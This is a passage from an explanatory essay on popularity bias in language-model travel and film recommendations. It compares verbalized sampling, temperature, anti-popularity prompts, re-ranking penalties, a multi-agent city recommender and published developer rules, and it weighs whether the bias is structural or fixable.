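When asked for the single best sight, a model tends to give its most typical answer. Zhang and colleagues traced part of this tendency to human ratings and designed a prompt to counteract it. In their method, *verbalized sampling*, the user asks the model to sample five responses at random from all the possible answers and to give a probability for each. In a variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10.

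One explanation for why asking a model for a distribution gives more varied answers is that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is a very typical joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is roughly the distribution in the training text. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for US states with probabilities, its figures, averaged over ten trials, closely matched how often a large body of training text mentions each state.

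The researchers also tested the method on 40 questions that each had at least 20 correct answers, collecting 100 responses per question. Verbalized sampling found more of the correct answers than direct requests did, and nearly all of its responses were still correct. But answering a question like these, such as by naming a state, doesn't require judging quality. In creative writing, the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, and asking for too many responses in one prompt also lowered quality.

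Much of the benefit may come from asking for several answers. In the same study, people rated how different the jokes in each pair were, from 1 to 4. Direct requests scored 1.83, requests for a list of jokes scored 2.93, and also asking for probabilities raised this only to 3.01. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems, where the three scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. The table shows the share of answers the models covered when they could give up to 100.

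| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| All answers, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Sights in a city are more like US states than like poems, so a traveller would probably do about as well by asking for 30 sights, but would then have to read about all 30 and choose between them.

Even if verbalized sampling worked perfectly, it would only restore the proportions in the training text. In the invented city of ten sights, human ratings raised the chance of naming A from 50% to 93%. Verbalized sampling would lower it back to 50%, which still reflects A's fame rather than its merit. The variant with a limit of 0.10 would exclude A, B and C, so using it would amount to asking for obscure sights.

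Raising the temperature has a similar effect, and *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* lists it as a way to reduce popularity bias. In the invented city, a temperature of 1.4 would lower A's chance from 93% to 83%. A temperature of 3 would undo the sharpening completely, but it would apply to every word the model writes, so the rest of the answer would probably stop making sense.

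Developers can also restore selected layers of a model to recover variety lost in later training. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), this gave the most varied answers in three model families while keeping precision high, although the result depended on the choice of layers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that sampling answers across several languages covers more cultural knowledge, which might help with questions such as which country has the best bread. These methods may not work as well in chatbots that search the web, since *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply combining prompts for variety with retrieved pages.

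### Telling the model to avoid the famous

A more direct approach is to tell the model how popular its recommendations should be. Lichtenberg and colleagues tried this in 2024 with film recommendations. Their milder instruction told the model to match the average popularity of the films the user had watched. The stronger one was "Recommend indie, niche, or less well-known movies, avoiding mainstream blockbusters."

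The table uses the same two measures as the earlier comparison of recommenders: popularity relative to the user's own films, and the hit rate.

| Instruction | GPT-4: popularity | GPT-4: hit rate | Claude 2.1: popularity | Claude 2.1: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.081 | 1.5 | 0.054 |
| Match the user's films | 1.4 | 0.065 | 1.2 | 0.044 |
| Avoid blockbusters | 0.4 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 0.020 |

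The milder instruction lowered both models' hit rates by about a fifth and hardly changed how popular GPT-4's recommendations were. The stronger one made GPT-4's recommendations much more obscure than the users' own films. Its hit rate fell by 94%, to below the 0.014 that Lichtenberg and colleagues got by giving everyone the same list of popular films.

Part of this loss comes from the test, whose data covered only about 10,000 films. The researchers point out that a niche film outside that set counted as a miss even if the user would have liked it. That can't explain most of GPT-4's drop, because the number of unusable titles rose only from about 0.9 to 1.5 in ten. A bigger problem is that the hit rate counts only films the users had already found for themselves, so their loss was probably smaller than the table shows. These models are also long out of date, and current ones may follow the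 milder instruction more closely.

### Subtracting a penalty for popularity

Developers don't have to rely on the model's idea of what is niche. They can have a program re-rank the candidates with a formula such as

score = (1 − λ) × fit − λ × popularity

where fit measures how well an item suits the user, both quantities run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies the formula to three invented sights.

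| Sight | Fit | Popularity | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.90 | 1.0 | **0.90** | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.85 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| Obscure | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | **0.18** |

With no penalty (λ = 0), the famous sight ranks first. At λ = 0.2, the middling sight does, and the user loses only 0.05 in fit. At λ = 0.6, the obscure sight comes first even though it fits worst, and the loss rises to 0.30. The top sight changes at λ = 0.08 and again at λ = 0.45. A small penalty is therefore enough to separate two sights that suit the user almost equally well, but with a large one, places start to rank first because they are unknown.

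The formula needs a number for popularity. In SynthTRIPs, Banerjee and colleagues calculated one for each city from its Tripadvisor reviews:

popularity = (reviews − fewest reviews) / (most reviews − fewest reviews)

If the least reviewed city has 1,000 reviews and the most reviewed has 101,000, a city with 41,000 scores 0.4. But if the most reviewed city had a million, the same city would score only 0.04 and avoid almost all of the penalty. Taking logarithms of the review counts first would reduce this problem.

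Fit is harder to measure. If a language model estimates it from text that contains more praise for famous sights, the estimates will favour those sights by an unknown amount, and the penalty will have to correct for that. The formula also applies the same penalty to a first-time visitor and to someone on a tenth trip, unless the developer sets λ separately for each user.

Training a model on recommendation data might improve its estimates of fit, but *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* cites several studies in which such training worsened popularity bias. It also describes D2LR, which counters this by giving less popular pieces of text more weight during training.

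### Three roles and a moderator

In *Collab-REC*, Banerjee and colleagues built a system to spread recommendations across European cities. Three copies of a language model each propose cities from a catalogue of 200. One focuses on the traveller's wishes, one on how popular a destination the traveller wants, and one on avoiding crowded places and seasons. An ordinary program then checks the proposals against a database, combines them into one list, rejects some cities and sends feedback for another round. The system usually stops after about four rounds.

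The table compares this system with a single model answering once. Both handled the same 900 queries and were scored on how many of the traveller's conditions the cities met.

| System | Conditions met | Gini index | Cities ever recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, alone | 46.5% | 0.71 | 66.0% |
| Claude, three roles, one round | 59.4% | 0.69 | 67.0% |
| Claude, three roles, several rounds | 65.7% | 0.65 | 81.5% |
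| Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone | 52.0% | 0.66 | 64.5% |
| Gemini, three roles, one round | 61.6% | 0.68 | 65.5% |
| Gemini, three roles, several rounds | 64.8% | 0.63 | 73.5% |
| Ten most popular cities for everyone | 67.6% | 0.95 | 5.0% |

The number of cities never recommended fell from 68 to 37 for Claude and from 71 to 53 for Gemini. Splitting the work into three roles hardly changed these numbers. The improvement came with the repeated rounds, probably because the program kept rejecting cities and the models had to propose others. The recommendations were still far from evenly spread, with a Gini index of 0.65.

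The 19-point improvement in conditions met overstates the full system's advantage. If the queries that Claude alone failed to answer were scored as zero, its valid answers met about 56% of the conditions, and the full system added only about nine percentage points to that. The program also checks cities against the kind of data that the researchers used to score the results, which gives the system an advantage over a model working from memory. Neither version met as many conditions as the fixed list of popular cities. The system's main achievement is coming close to that list while recommending many more places.

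Four rounds took about 60 seconds with Gemini and 87 with Claude, which is slow for a chatbot. Gemini used about 44,000 tokens per round, or roughly 176,000 for a list of cities after four rounds. Recommendations fit slightly worse after all ten rounds than after stopping early. The queries were synthetic, so the experiment can't show whether travellers would prefer the new lists or visit the cities on them.

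### What the developers' rules ask for

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, from 2024, included defaults such as asking clarifying questions when necessary, assuming an objective point of view, expressing uncertainty, and encouraging fairness and kindness.

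Applying these general principles to rankings takes some interpretation. For "the best sights in Rome", a clarifying question would reveal the user's criterion. But the same version also tells models to be as helpful as possible, and many people would rather have a list than a question. A model could serve both aims by naming five sights, stating the criterion it assumed and offering to use another. For a request to rank strangers by friendliness, the principles of fairness and of expressing uncertainty both seem to count against ranking them.

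OpenAI calls the Spec "inherently underspecified". In one experiment, OpenAI had a model rank four possible answers according to the Spec and compared the result with people's rankings. It warned that the interpretation of the Spec would depend on which model did the ranking. Two chatbots that follow the same rules could therefore treat the same comparison differently.

In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good values and judgement to strict rules, and they reject help that is "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt". A reply that listed ten meanings of "best" and recommended nothing would fit that description. They also warn that training a model to follow even a narrow rule can affect its behaviour much more widely, which is a reason not to ban all subjective comparisons.

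However, the constitution allows firm rules where errors are serious or individual judgement may not be reliable enough, and it generally puts ethics before helpfulness. It could therefore allow a rule against inferring strangers' character from photographs. The face experiments described earlier are good reason to doubt models' judgement on that task.

Published rules describe intended behaviour, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always follow theirs. Researchers would have to test models trained with and without the rules on the same comparisons to find out what the rules achieve.

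### Whether the bias can be fixed

Kerche and colleagues doubt that any of this will remove the bias. They argue it is structural, because models learn from text shaped by centuries of unequal power over who documented whom. Web search has the same gaps wherever local archives are thin, and companies have commercial reasons to prefer generic answers.

Kerche and colleagues still recommend that developers publish how much of their data comes from each region and how often their models refuse questions about it. Developers could also pay communities to digitise local archives, give local sources more weight, and demand evidence before a model links a place to intelligence or beauty. Governments could require separate performance figures for different regions and protect researchers who run controversial audits. Kerche and colleagues expect these measures "at best" to reduce harm and expose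 blind spots. A company might improve its audit score without changing much else, and local sources can help only where they exist and communities agree to share them.

They also suggest that readers ask three questions about any answer concerning a place:

- Who is missing?
- Which measurable stand-in is doing the work?
- Does the text read like a cliché?

The second question works well on the reply about Rome for art lovers quoted at the start, which put the Colosseum first and mentioned its UNESCO status. UNESCO listings are easy to count but a poor guide to where to see paintings. The third question would catch phrases such as "a serene escape from bustling city life". The first is the most important and the hardest to answer, because a reader who doesn't know Rome can't tell what the list leaves out. Asking the model what is missing helps only with places it has learned about. Kerche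 and colleagues don't test whether the questions change anyone's decisions.

Lichtenberg and colleagues encourage developers to measure popularity bias and try simple prompts to reduce it before releasing a system. *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* suggests that language models may amplify the bias, but argues that developers can counter this by adding the debiasing and diversification techniques of older recommender systems.

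These views lead to different predictions. If the bias is structural, a remedy designed for one measure should leave the rankings much the same on questions it wasn't designed for. If the bias is reducible, improvements should carry over to new questions and involve smaller trade-offs as methods get better.

The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4 rejected stereotypes when asked about them directly but applied them when assigning workshops, as the structural view predicts. But Claude, Mistral and Qwen favoured the Global South on subjective questions, so the preference for rich countries isn't inevitable. Supporters of the structural view could reply that this is just another bias, but they would need to specify in advance which results would count against their view.

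Popularity bias seems the easiest to reduce. The instruction to avoid blockbusters overcorrected for it in the film test, and repeated rejections brought many more cities into the recommendations. But no technique can determine how often a system should recommend each option. An engineer can make a system recommend Ioannina as often as Prague, but whether it should depends on what travellers want and how many visitors each city can take.

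To test the two views directly, researchers could let a developer reduce the bias on a random half of the place audit's 311 questions by any method, then ask the model the other half. If the gap between rich and poor places shrank about equally on both halves, it would be hard to maintain that technical fixes only hide the problem. If it shrank only on the first half, Kerche and colleagues would have much stronger evidence than they have now.
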